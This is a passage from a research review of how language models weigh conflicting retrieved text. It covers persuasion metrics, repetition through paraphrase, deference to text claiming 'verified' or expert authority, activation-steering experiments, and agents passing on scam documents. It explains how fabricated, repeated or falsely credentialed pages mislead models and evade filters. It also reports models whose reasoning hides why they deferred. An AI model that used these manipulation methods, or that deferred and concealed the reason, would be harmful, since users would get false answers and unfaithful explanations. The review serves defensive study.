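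*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compares two well-known studies of such conflicts that seem to disagree. In the 2021 study, models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time, while in the 2024 study they switched to the document's answer about 96% of the time. The 2021 researchers had replaced a name in an existing passage, so the rest of the passage still fitted the original name. The 2024 researchers used fluent passages written to support the false answer. Jeripity Venkata attributes most of the gap to this difference. If that is right, a false page is most persuasive when it is consistent throughout, and that consistency also gives a filter less to detect.

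### Three measures of persuadability

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) give a model a yes-or-no question and two paragraphs, one supporting each answer. A paragraph's win rate is the share of its pairings in which the model gives the answer that paragraph supports. For example, a paragraph paired with five opposing paragraphs, once in each order, is tested ten times. If the model gives the answer it supports in seven of those tests, its win rate is 70%.

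The win rate counts only final answers, so it misses a model that goes from 95% to 55% sure of the same answer. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, use the probabilities instead. Let *p(a | q)* be the probability that the model gives to answer *a* when it sees only the question *q*, and *p(a | c, q)* the probability after it also reads a text *c*. The persuasion score of the text is

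the sum, over all answers *a*, of *p(a | c, q)* × log [ *p(a | c, q)* / *p(a | q)* ].

The score is zero if the text changes nothing, and it rises as the difference between the two sets of probabilities grows. Averaging it over many texts gives the susceptibility score, which measures how easily the model's answer to that question changes.

Plasticity is simpler. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, defines it as the mean absolute change in the probability of "yes" after the model reads the documents. Here is an example with three questions:

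| Question | Probability of "yes" before reading | Probability of "yes" after reading | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.20 |

The fall on question 1 cancels the rise on question 2, so the average probability of "yes" has not changed, but the plasticity is 0.20. For question 1 alone, the persuasion score would be 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.7) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.3), or about 0.19.

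None of these measures shows whether the change was an improvement. If the true answer to questions 1 and 2 is "yes", the documents made the model's answer wrong on one question and right on the other, but both changes raise the plasticity by the same amount.

### Relevance and marks of credibility

To build the ConflictingQA dataset, Wan and colleagues had GPT-4 write contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and then searched Google for pages on each side. This produced 238 questions and 2,208 paragraphs for LLaMA-2 Chat, the model they studied most closely. They told the models to use only the supplied text because they wanted to compare the paragraphs, not the models' existing opinions.

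With every model except GPT-4, paragraphs that a retrieval model scored as similar to the question tended to win. Reading difficulty and range of vocabulary made no difference. The researchers then edited the paragraphs that supported "yes" and compared each edit with adding a polite closing line. Adding scientific references or more information, or making the tone more objective, had no effect or made the paragraph slightly less convincing, although people do care about things like references and tone when they judge web pages. Edits that tied the paragraph more visibly to the question raised its win rate substantially, though some of them barely changed the content.

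Du and colleagues found a similar effect of relevance in Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They tested 122 kinds of fact, such as the capital of a country, and wrote 600 short statements for each. A statement counted as relevant if it named the subject of the question. Depending on model size, relevant statements were significantly more persuasive than irrelevant ones for 95% to 100% of the kinds of fact on open questions, and for 83% to 100% on yes-or-no questions. Confident wording, such as beginning with "definitely", helped mainly on yes-or-no questions. Du and colleagues suspect that the models may simply associate "definitely" with "yes".

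Some of this is what a user would want, since a model asked about the capital of Slovenia should ignore a statement about Peru. The edits by Wan and colleagues are more worrying because they made paragraphs more convincing without adding evidence. But the models in both studies are now old, and Wan and colleagues showed them only two paragraphs at a time. Their result also concerns the style of the text, not its stated source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) later tested 13 open models in *Whose Facts Win?* and found that the models gave more weight to claims attributed to a government or a newspaper than to claims attributed to private individuals.

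No filter flags a page for being relevant. In a RAG system, a page that closely matches the question is more likely to be retrieved, and these results suggest that the model is then more likely to follow it over the other pages.

### Repetition

A real search usually returns more than two pages. Naphade's dataset, GroupQA, therefore has 15,058 documents for 1,635 contentious yes-or-no questions, or about nine per question, split almost evenly between yes and no. Its collection method resembles ConflictingQA's. Two language models had to agree on which side each document took, and 99% of the labels were correct in a manual check of 100 documents. About three-quarters of the documents received the lowest of three ratings for strength of evidence.

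Naphade first gave four models all the documents for each question. For 200 randomly chosen questions, the models then received up to ten documents, all of which opposed their initial answer. In one condition the documents came from different pages, and in the other they were paraphrases of a single document.

| Model | Answers changed by the full mixed set | Answers changed by distinct opposing documents | Answers changed by paraphrases of one opposing document |
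|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 17.1% | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 21.5% | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.4% | 67.3% | 73.7% |

Contentious questions have no answer key, and a changed answer may be an improvement, so these figures are not flip rates. Still, ten paraphrases of one page contain no more evidence than the page itself, so they should not be more persuasive than ten separate pages.

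When an answer changed, it took 1.7 to 2.2 paraphrases on average, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 distinct documents. With Llama-3.1-70B, distinct documents were more effective when there were only one or two of them, but paraphrases overtook them as the number grew. Naphade compares the effect of paraphrases with the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to judge a statement as truer after hearing it repeatedly. *CogBias* (2026) cites a review of 61 studies that found a medium-sized effect in people.

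The advantage of paraphrases is less certain than the table suggests. If the two conditions were independent samples of 200 questions, each gap would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Two of the four gaps are under seven points, although all four favor paraphrases. The comparison may also be uneven, because a language model can write as many paraphrases as needed, while GroupQA averages fewer than five documents on each side of a question. The experiment may often have run out of distinct documents before reaching ten.

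Schuster, Gautam and Markert separate repetition from agreement more cleanly. They showed 13 models two tables that disagreed about an invented person, place or organisation, one from a government body and the other from a social media account. Most models preferred the government's version. The researchers then showed the social media table twice. When they attributed the copies to two different accounts, the models' preference moved by an average of 34 percentage points, enough for all 13 to favour the social media version. When both copies came from the same account, it moved by 30 points. When a single table named both accounts as its source, it moved by only six. The models responded mostly to the repeated text and hardly at all to the number of accounts behind it. Telling them that repetition should not influence their choice reduced the effect, but in most cases did not restore their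 original preferences.

Other tests suggest that the effect depends on the model and the task. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) found that repetition raised the truth ratings of two small open models, Gemma-3-4b and Qwen2.5-7B, but not those of GPT-5-nano. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) asked models about invented events, so the models had no prior answer, and none of the documents contradicted one another. Llama-3.1-8B answered 72.6% of the questions correctly from one document, 72.1% from five copies of it and 71.6% from five paraphrases. With five documents of different genres, such as a news story and a blog post, it answered 87.8% correctly.

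Ross and colleagues consider their result somewhat contrary to the earlier ones. But their experiment measures whether a model can find an undisputed answer, while the earlier two measure which side it takes in a dispute. All three results can be true if repetition matters mainly when there is something to override.

A filter that examines one document at a time cannot detect repetition, because each paraphrase is an ordinary page on its own. A system could compare the documents and remove exact copies, but finding paraphrases requires a judgement about meaning. Honest sources can also resemble each other, since news sites reword the same agency report and two independent witnesses may say the same thing in nearly the same words. Schuster, Gautam and Markert warn that removing duplicates from a realistic collection would be much harder than in their experiment, and wrong without considering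 the sources.

### Order, reasoning and self-reports

Naphade also gave models one document on each side and varied the order. All four models were more likely to keep their initial answer when the document supporting it came first. For Llama-3.1-70B the difference was 3.5%, which is small compared with the effect of repetition. A filter that reads pages can't detect this effect, because order isn't a property of any page. Naphade suggests shuffling the documents. This would stop the same page from benefiting every time, but some page would still have the advantage in each answer.

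When the models started with a document on each side, they needed more additional evidence before they changed their answers, and paraphrases became less effective. Distinct documents became more effective than paraphrases with Llama-3.1-70B, although paraphrases sometimes remained stronger with the smaller models. Naphade therefore recommends that systems deliberately search for dissenting pages. An attacker who fills the results with versions of one claim benefits when no page disputes it.

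Asking the models to reason step by step changed the average probability of "yes" by less than half a percentage point. Naphade concludes that the reasoning mostly justifies an answer the model has already reached. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because the models were asked to reason only after giving their first answer. An average can also hide rises and falls that cancel out, as in the example above, but a plot of individual answers shows little movement too.

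Models are also poor at reporting what influenced them. On 200 questions, Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document would change its answer most if removed, then removed each document in turn to check. The model named the right one 26% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing among nine documents. That is much too unreliable for a user who wants to know which page to check. Wan and colleagues also found that the ratings models gave to a paragraph had little to do with how often it won.

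### Whether larger models move less

Naphade reports that larger models are harder to persuade, with a plasticity of 0.0074 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.075 for DeepSeek-R1-8B. The paper's own table of averages undermines this tenfold gap. In the table, the average probability of "yes" rises from 0.681 to 0.688 for Llama and from 0.551 to 0.629 for DeepSeek. These differences, 0.007 and 0.078, are almost the same as the reported plasticities, so the paper seems to have subtracted one average from the other instead of averaging the absolute changes. A true plasticity can't be smaller than the difference between the averages, but it can be much larger. Llama also changed its answer on 12.1% of the questions, which is hard to reconcile with an average change of 0.0074 unless those answers were already almost evenly balanced between "yes" and "no".

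The paper's other evidence on size is a test of ten Llama and Qwen models on 100 questions. The fitted curve is

plasticity = 0.180 × *x*<sup>−0.097</sup>,

where *x* is the number of parameters in billions. It gives about 0.15 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.12 for one with 70 billion. The larger model moves about a fifth less, not nine-tenths less. The curve accounts for 47% of the variation between the ten models, so much of the rest may come from how their developers built and trained them.

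A modest trend among open models is weak evidence about the most capable models. Jeripity Venkata tested several of the most capable ones in 2026 on 450 questions, many of them about films and books. When one sentence with a wrong answer came before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated that answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%.

These figures exaggerate how easily a web page would mislead these models. The sentence was part of the user's own message, so a model could reasonably take it as a premise. The models also answered only 46% to 62% of the questions correctly without help, so on the rest they had no correct answer to give up. When a model had answered in an earlier turn and the user then said that a new source disagreed, the rate was 85.1% for Claude, 84.0% for GPT-5.5 and 96.0% for Gemini. On 100 of the questions, telling these models to rely on their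 own knowledge and not the document reduced the rate to between 6% and 12%. Two open models, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3, still followed the document 51% and 71% of the time.

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) compared small and large versions of the same open models and found no systematic effect of size on how often outdated documents overturned correct answers. A model's knowledge of the particular question seems to matter more. In Jeripity Venkata's test with an earlier answer, GPT-5.5 changed its answer 94.6% of the time on obscure subjects and 71.0% on famous ones. Du and colleagues had found the same pattern in Pythia, whose answers about familiar subjects tended to be harder to change.

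### Warranted updating and being misled

A model that never changed its answer could not be misled by retrieved text, but it would also gain nothing from retrieval. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) cites an earlier finding that when a model disagrees with the results of a commercial search engine, the model is right 47.4% of the time. A model that always kept its own answer would therefore be wrong in slightly more than half of these conflicts, and one that always adopted the search engine's answer would do little better.

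A useful test has to include true documents as well as false ones. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) used a language model to write two matched passages for each of 3,629 questions, one supporting the correct answer and the other supporting a plausible false answer. About half the questions concerned events before the tested models' training data ended, and the rest concerned later events. The basic prompt told the models that the passage might be wrong and that they should give the answer they believed.

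| Model | Earlier events: adopted the false answer | Earlier events: correct with the true passage | Later events: adopted the false answer | Later events: correct with the true passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 77.4% | 93.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 82.9% | 88.8% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 82.1% | 84.2% | 94.1% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 92.3% | 92.0% | 86.9% |
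| o4-mini | 33.9% | 85.8% | 80.5% | 86.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not tested | not tested | 71.6% | 71.6% |

In the columns for later events, the models answered at most 10% of the questions without a passage. A true passage raised that to between 72% and 87%, but the models accepted false passages about as readily. On earlier events, GPT-5.1 and o4-mini rejected many false passages while still making good use of true ones, because they often knew the answer already.

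A prompt that sounds cautious can lead a model to adopt more false answers. Lai and Huang tried a prompt that told the model to verify that the passage was trustworthy, but also to use it as the main basis for the answer. On earlier events, GPT-5.1 then adopted 74.8% of the false answers, up from 42.7%. Its accuracy with true passages fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, mostly because it declined to answer. Another prompt warned that the passage might be deliberately misleading and told the model to give priority to its own knowledge. With this warning, GPT-5.1 recovered 546 of the 552 correct answers it had lost to false passages under the verification prompt, and its accuracy with true passages stayed within one percentage point of the original. On the most recent events, however, o4-mini had not learned the facts it needed to correct false passages, and it still adopted 75.2% of the false answers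 with the warning, compared with 82.3% under the basic prompt.

Ahmed and colleagues used statements based on official sources that had once been correct, whereas the false passages in FutureBench are invented. They collected 317 cases in which medical advice, law, software documentation or a platform's policy had reversed, and counted a failure only when a model was right without the document and wrong with it. When the models weren't told to trust the outdated document, it changed 30% of Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers and 37% of Qwen2.5-7B's to wrong ones. When they were told to follow it, the rates were 66% and 75%. In a stress test with such an instruction, 74 of GPT-5.5's 83 correct medical answers became wrong, so that result partly measures instruction-following. The open models followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials.

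In 50 of the cases, the researchers kept the document the same and changed only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering. The right answer depended on whether the old advice was still in force on that date. The date alone made little difference to the answers. When the prompt also stated when the advice stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format.

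Large models can therefore update correctly when a document is identified as expired, but few documents are labelled that way. Favouring recent documents in the search results reduced the failures by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points when the recorded dates were accurate. It did little when dates were missing, and wrong dates could put the outdated document first. An old official guideline has careful wording, a real author and no instructions to the model, so a syntactic filter would normally pass it.

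## Deference to text that claims authority

Source deference is the tendency to accept a claim because the text attributes it to an authoritative source. An outdated official guideline influences a model partly because an official body wrote it, and a web page can claim the same standing without having it. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user, whether or not the user is right. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues, 2026) traces sycophancy to training on human ratings, because raters often prefer answers that match their own beliefs. Developers have worked on sycophancy for years, but a model that has learned to contradict its user may still accept what a retrieved page claims, because the page is not the user's opinion.

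### The same wrong answer from a user and from a source

Kumar and Chopra measured both tendencies in five open-weight models and three commercial ones. Each trivia question had a right answer and a plausible wrong one, and the model replied in a short sentence. In one version, a note attributed the wrong answer to a "verified source". In another, the user claimed to be an expert and said they were "pretty sure" of the same wrong answer.

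The first column of figures gives the flip rate for the source note. The second compares how much the user and the source each raised the share of wrong answers on a matched set of 1,024 questions.

| Model | Flip rate with the "verified source" note | User's effect compared with the source's |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 87.5% | 1% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 82.9% | 75% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 82.8% | Similar |
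| GPT-OSS-20B | 65.4% | 26% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 62.9% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 44.9% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% | None |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.6% | Neither had an effect |

Grok-4.20 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed their answers when the user was wrong, but they abandoned 88% and 45% of their correct answers, respectively, in deference to a source that the prompt never identified, so both would have passed a test that covered only sycophancy.

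Kumar and Chopra also varied the strength of the notes' wording in tests of the five open models, keeping the question and the wrong answer fixed. Hedged notes always flipped the fewest answers and "verified" ones the most, but the wordings in between did not always follow the order of their strength. Gemma-4 was wrong 10% of the time without a note, about 13% after a hedged note, 21% after a confident note with no named source, and 66% after a mild reference to a verified source. Confident wording alone therefore explains little of the effect in this model.

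The comparison between user and source is not perfectly even, because "verified" is stronger than "pretty sure" and the two claims appeared in different places. In a stricter version, the prompt named the speaker and then quoted the same sentence in both cases. The models still agreed with the source more often than with the user, by 20 percentage points in Qwen3.5, 50 in GPT-OSS and 34 in OLMo-3.1. But the prompt called the source a verified expert and the user just a user, so some of the gap may reflect expertise.

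Most of these tests put the claim in a bare note. When Kumar and Chopra moved it into a block marked as a retrieved document, four open models gave the wrong answer less often, but still between 41% and 70% of the time, compared with 83% to 98% for the note in the same test. The test involved no real search, so the figures apply only when a false page has already reached the model.

### Removing the deference from inside the model

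If one internal process caused both kinds of agreement, a cure for sycophancy might also cure source deference. Kumar and Chopra tested this with the model's activations, the internal numbers that some instruction detectors also monitor. At a given layer, the activations for one token form a long list, or vector. The test had four steps:

1. They ran the model on many questions without any claim and averaged the activations at a chosen layer and position, which gave a vector *μ*<sub>N</sub>.
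2. They did the same with the wrong answer attributed to the source, which gave *μ*<sub>W</sub>.
3. They subtracted the first average from the second and scaled the result to length 1. This "source direction", *v*, is the average change that the source's claim causes. They calculated a user direction in the same way.
4. While the model answered, they removed the part of each activation vector *h* that lay along *v*, and counted how often the model still gave the wrong answer.

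The removal in the last step follows the formula

*h′* = *h* − *α*(*h·v*)*v*,

where *α* sets the strength and 1 removes the whole component. For example, if *h* is (3, 4) and *v* is (1, 0), then *h·v* is 3 and *h′* is (0, 4). The model keeps everything except what it had encoded along *v*.

| Model | Direction removed | Change in agreement with a wrong source | Change in agreement with a wrong user |
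|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 points | −16.8 points |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

Removing the source direction cut agreement with the source by 64 to 78 points, while removing the user direction cut it by at most 11. The two directions were less clearly separated in their effects on agreement with the user. In OLMo-3.1, removing the source direction reduced this agreement slightly more than removing the user direction did.

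The result is surprising because the two directions are almost parallel. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.995 in GPT-OSS and about 0.9 in the other two models. At 0.995, removing the user direction leaves only about a tenth of the source direction's length, yet GPT-OSS still agreed with the source almost as often. Kumar and Chopra suggest that most of each direction encodes that someone has endorsed an answer, and a small remainder encodes who it was. They did not isolate the two parts, so this is an interpretation.

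A second experiment supports this. Kumar and Chopra left the prompt unchanged and shifted the models' activations for the claim from the pattern typical of a source towards that of a user. This closed 55% to 61% of the gap in agreement between sources and users, and the opposite shift made the models agree with users more.

Three models do not fit the account. In OLMo-2, removing a direction for the model's general assistant persona reduced agreement with the source as much as removing the source direction did, so the test could not separate the effects of the two directions. Gemma-4 often deferred to sources, but no direction that Kumar and Chopra tried controlled this reliably. Gemini-3.1-Pro did not defer, and its internals are not public, so nobody outside Google can use this method to explain why. The scoring program also could not parse about 23% of Gemini's answers, though that is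 unlikely to hide a large effect.

Kumar and Chopra do not offer the method as a defence against prompt injection. Removing a related direction, fitted to correct and incorrect endorsements together, reduced Qwen3.5's wrong answers from 42.7% to 5.2%, but it reduced GPT-OSS's only from 59.9% to 44.0%. They often chose the layer that gave the largest effect, so such figures are close to best cases. They also did not test whether the altered models could still learn from a correct source.

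### Rank and credentials

Models also distinguish between degrees of expertise. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) gave three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters questions from US medical licensing exams. Each question came with the same wrong hint, attributed to a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician. On questions the models had answered correctly without a hint, the physician's hint reduced accuracy to 15% for Llama, 29% for Qwen and 34% for Gemma. Although the prompt didn't tell the models to rank these people, accuracy rose steadily as the rank fell, and the first-year student's hint had almost no effect.

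Unlike Kumar and Chopra, Joswin and colleagues found no general direction for authority. Adding the activation change that a physician's hint caused on one question reproduced 63% to 82% of the flips, but adding the average change across questions reproduced at most 7%. The answer format may explain why the two studies differ. Joswin and colleagues had models answer with a letter and measured activations deep in the network, just before that letter. The change probably encodes which letter the physician suggested, so averaging across questions with different suggested letters would cancel most of it out.

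Joswin and colleagues also conclude that the hint erases the correct answer from the model. They trained simple classifiers to read the correct answer from the model's activations when no hint was given, and these classifiers failed when a hint was present. But such classifiers could also fail if the answer had moved elsewhere in the model, so their failure doesn't establish that the answer was erased.

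Nguyen and colleagues studied which words lead a model to defer to a claimed expert. They gave five 8-billion-parameter models exam questions, along with a short biography of an invented professor and a sentence endorsing a wrong answer. The models adopted that answer between 34% and 96% of the time, depending on the model and the layout. The rates were highest when two experts agreed, and instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained to follow requests, deferred more than their untuned versions. The researchers also estimated how much each token contributed to the answer. In four of the five models, the endorsement accounted for a larger share of the professor's influence when the model deferred than when it did not.

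They take this to mean that models respond more to assertion than to credentials. However, the endorsing sentence appealed to a renowned authority and the latest research, so it was partly a credential. The result is compatible with the medical study, since a model has to read the endorsement to know which answer the expert favours, but the expert's rank can still determine whether the model follows it.

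Nguyen and colleagues then altered the models' activations and reduced deference in every condition, in one case from 96% to 25%. The best results for four of the five models fell between 24% and 26%. A model guessing at random among four options would pick the professor's answer 25% of the time, so the low rates alone don't show that the models had returned to the answers they would give without the professor's input.

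### Why larger models defer more in some studies

*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* covers only small models, and studies that compare model sizes have conflicting results. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) report that larger models deferred more to false legal texts. They wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one European Union law affects another, for instance by repealing it. The models answered without documents, with the correct documents, and with versions in which the researchers had changed a date, an exception or the relation between two laws. The altered versions never stated the wrong answer outright, and the prompt allowed the models to disregard misleading text. Molfetta and colleagues repeated the experiment with medical questions.

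| Model | Law: no text | Law: correct text | Law: altered text | Medicine: no text | Medicine: correct text | Medicine: altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% | 62.6% | 63.7% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% | 67.3% | 68.1% | 18.9% |
| Mistral 14B | 53.4% | 87.3% | 19.5% | 67.6% | 68.8% | 13.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9% | 88.4% | 13.7% | 80.7% | 82.9% | 51.5% |
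| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% | 84.1% | 86.4% | 54.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% | 86.9% | 89.7% | 18.8% |

In law, the larger models scored lower with altered texts, but the models also come from different developers, so size alone may not explain the difference. The two GPT-OSS models scored almost the same, 13.7% and 13.4%, although one is six times the size of the other. Llama was least affected by the altered laws but also gained least from the correct ones, so it may simply rely less on documents. In medicine, the GPT-OSS models resisted false texts far better than the smaller models, but Gemini did not.

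The contrast arises partly because models depend more on the documents for legal questions. Correct legal texts raised accuracy by 21 to 36 points, whereas correct medical texts raised it by less than three. Few models appear to have learned which EU regulation extended which other one, so they have to rely on the documents, and a model that reads them more carefully is more likely to draw the wrong conclusion from an altered date. For medical questions, a model with enough medical knowledge can detect that an altered text conflicts with it.

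The result also depends on whether a study measures how often a model defers or how much deferring harms its answers. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) gave small language models a separate prediction program as a tool. Models with 3 and 7 billion parameters both agreed with the tool at least 96% of the time. Deferring harmed the larger model's answers more, because its own reasoning and its other tools could beat the program in some cases. A 1.5-billion-parameter model agreed only 60% of the time, but departing from the tool mostly made its answers worse.

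A pilot study with four Claude models suggests that a model can become more sceptical of one kind of source while still trusting another. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) had each model answer a yes-or-no question about a medical scan, then gave it a false finding and let it answer again. The finding came either from an image-analysis tool or from a sentence quoting a radiologist. The table shows how often the models changed their answers.

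| Model | Correct first answers | Flipped by the tool | Flipped by the radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 42.9% | 85.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 20.0% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 7.7% | 76.9% |

The most advanced model gave up 10 of 13 correct answers to an unnamed radiologist, though it looks robust when judged by the tool alone. The samples are tiny, and Roy and colleagues warn that the two conditions differ in more than the source. The radiologist's words were in the user's message, so the models may have treated them partly as the user's own view. Sonnet 5 also called the tool in only 8 of its 15 cases, and its flip rate on those was 37.5%. Greater skill at reading scans doesn't explain the trend, because Haiku 4.5 was the most accurate without help and Opus 5 the least.

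### Reasoning reduces deference and can hide it

A model that works through a problem before answering may notice that an expert is wrong. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, using about 3,000 questions with known answers, many of them in mathematics. Either the user or a Stanford professor suggested a wrong answer. The table shows the flip rates.

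| Model | User, direct answer | User, with reasoning | Professor, direct answer | Professor, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.3% | 8.2% | 83.9% | 20.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 23.9% | 77.3% | 44.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5% | 25.1% | 50.7% | 18.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.9% | 14.5% | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% | 16.0% | 25.1% |

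Reasoning helped five of the six models, often greatly, but made Claude 3.5 Sonnet worse. The professor was usually more persuasive than the user, except with Llama when it reasoned. All six models are now old, but the direct-answer columns give context for the medical licensing study, which also allowed only a letter as an answer.

When a model still chose the professor's answer, its reasoning often obscured the cause. Feng and colleagues found reasoning that supported one answer before the model abruptly chose another, and reasoning that reached the professor's answer through invented facts or arithmetic errors. The length, vocabulary, grammar and tone of the text barely changed, so a program that checked those features would have detected little. Even when reasoning kept a model from giving the wrong answer, the text usually did not mention the suggestion.

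Joswin and colleagues describe a model that correctly worked out that a patient with untreated diabetes would have low bicarbonate in the urine. After a physician's hint, it repeated the same reasoning but chose an option with high bicarbonate. In the study by Roy and colleagues, Opus 5 first described a patient's diaphragm as normally domed. After reading the radiologist's false claim, it reported that the dome was gone, "in agreement with the reviewing radiologist". Anyone who saw only the second answer would think the model had read the scan independently.

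Molfetta and colleagues suspect that reasoning makes models more likely to rationalise a false document. This is compatible with the results of Feng and colleagues. A professor's bare opinion adds no premises, so a model can redo the calculation and get the right answer. But if a law has been altered to include a false date, the model takes that date as a premise, and careful reasoning from it reliably leads to a false conclusion.

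### From answers to choices

Kumar and Chopra tested answers to questions, but they did not test whether the same deference changes what an agent does next. Song, Park and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this in *Source Preference in the Wild*. They had 12 models search the web for products, hotels and academic papers and then select some of the results. They compared items that met the same requirements and rotated the order of the list so that each item appeared in every position.

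Every model favoured some websites and avoided others, and the models largely agreed on which. Ten of the 12 preferred Booking.com, for example, and half avoided Expedia. These preferences could outweigh quality. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent chose only one of them. When the worse item came from a preferred site and the better one from an avoided site, agents typically chose the worse item 68% of the time. When the sites were swapped, they chose it 2% of the time.

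Song and colleagues changed only the source shown with each item, because a site's items might also differ in ways the requirements missed. The same title and description did better under a preferred site's name than under an avoided one's, in every model and all three domains. Newer Qwen and Llama models had stronger preferences than older ones. When the researchers trained agents on examples where one source usually had the better item, the agents learned to favour that source. The experiment ends when an agent selects an item, before it spends any money.

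### Why a filter cannot remove "verified"

Some deference to sources is sensible. In *AuthorityBench*, Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026) asked five open models to rate the standing of 10,000 websites and compared the ratings with PageRank, a Google score that is high for pages that other important pages link to. When models scored a list of sites by name alone, the correlation with PageRank was 0.67 for Qwen3-8B and 0.74 for Qwen3-32B, where 1 is perfect agreement in rank. Adding text from the sites reduced it to 0.29 and 0.63. The models generally judged standing better without the sites' text, though the text did help with pairs of sites that ranked close together.

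Yao and colleagues then collected 120 yes-or-no questions, each with ten pages deliberately drawn from both prominent and obscure sites. Given all ten pages, the models answered 51% to 58% of the questions correctly, barely better than chance. Keeping only the page whose address the model rated highest raised accuracy by 6 to 18 percentage points. Keeping only the page most relevant to the question lowered accuracy for four of the five models. The question set is small, and PageRank measures prominence rather than accuracy, but a system that hid every source from its model would discard useful evidence.

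The signals in the two kinds of experiment differ in who controls them. A page's author can't easily give it a government web address, but can easily add the word "verified". Schuster, Gautam and Markert found that models also favour better-known sources over obscure ones of the same type, and the author can attribute a claim to a well-known source that never made it.

A rule that flags the word "verified" would do no better than guessing on Kumar and Chopra's notes. They ran every question with the same note endorsing the right answer as well as a wrong one, so the rule would flag all the true notes along with the false ones. Deleting the word would also remove information readers need, because laboratories, regulators and newspapers use it when they have checked something.

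A narrower rule might delete the word "verified" only where nobody had verified anything. To apply that rule to a page that gives a museum's "verified" closing time, the filter would need the actual closing time from the museum.

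## Misleading content and the choices of AI agents

Agents choose what to report, recommend and click, and their users often see only the result. A user can look up a closing time that the agent got wrong, but may not know which pages the agent read to produce a short list of charities, or why it relied on them.

### What a research agent passes on

Schlichtkrull tested the first of these choices, what to report. Each of 60 scenarios gave a model a user's task and a misleading document it had supposedly found while working on that task. The model had to say yes or no to passing the information on and briefly explain why. Claude Opus 4 drafted the scenarios, and Schlichtkrull edited them by hand to make them more plausible. One document advertised a trading service with steady returns of 8% to 12% a month, which would more than double an investor's money in a year.

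Across 19 models, the answer was yes in 1,000 of 1,140 cases, or 87.7%. Claude Sonnet 4 passed on the fewest documents, 61.7%. Command R+, Command A and Gemma 3 4B passed on the most, 98.3%. There were ten scenarios in each of six areas:

| Area | Average passed on | Lowest rate for any model |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | 99.5% | 90% |
| Useless products | 97.9% | 80% |
| Law | 97.4% | 90% |
| Politics | 88.9% | 60% |
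| Healthcare | 72.6% | 0% |
| Finance | 70.0% | 20% |

These averages come from the paper's results for each model. The averages it prints are up to 2.4 percentage points higher.

Only one model, DeepSeek-R1, rejected a fake charity, and it rejected only one of ten. Schlichtkrull had expected charities to be a weak point because donations peak just after a disaster, when the web has little reliable evidence about who is collecting the money. But the models in this experiment couldn't search the web, so a shortage of online evidence can't explain the result. A simpler explanation is that an appeal for donations seldom conflicts with anything a model learned in training, whereas a promise of 8% monthly returns does.

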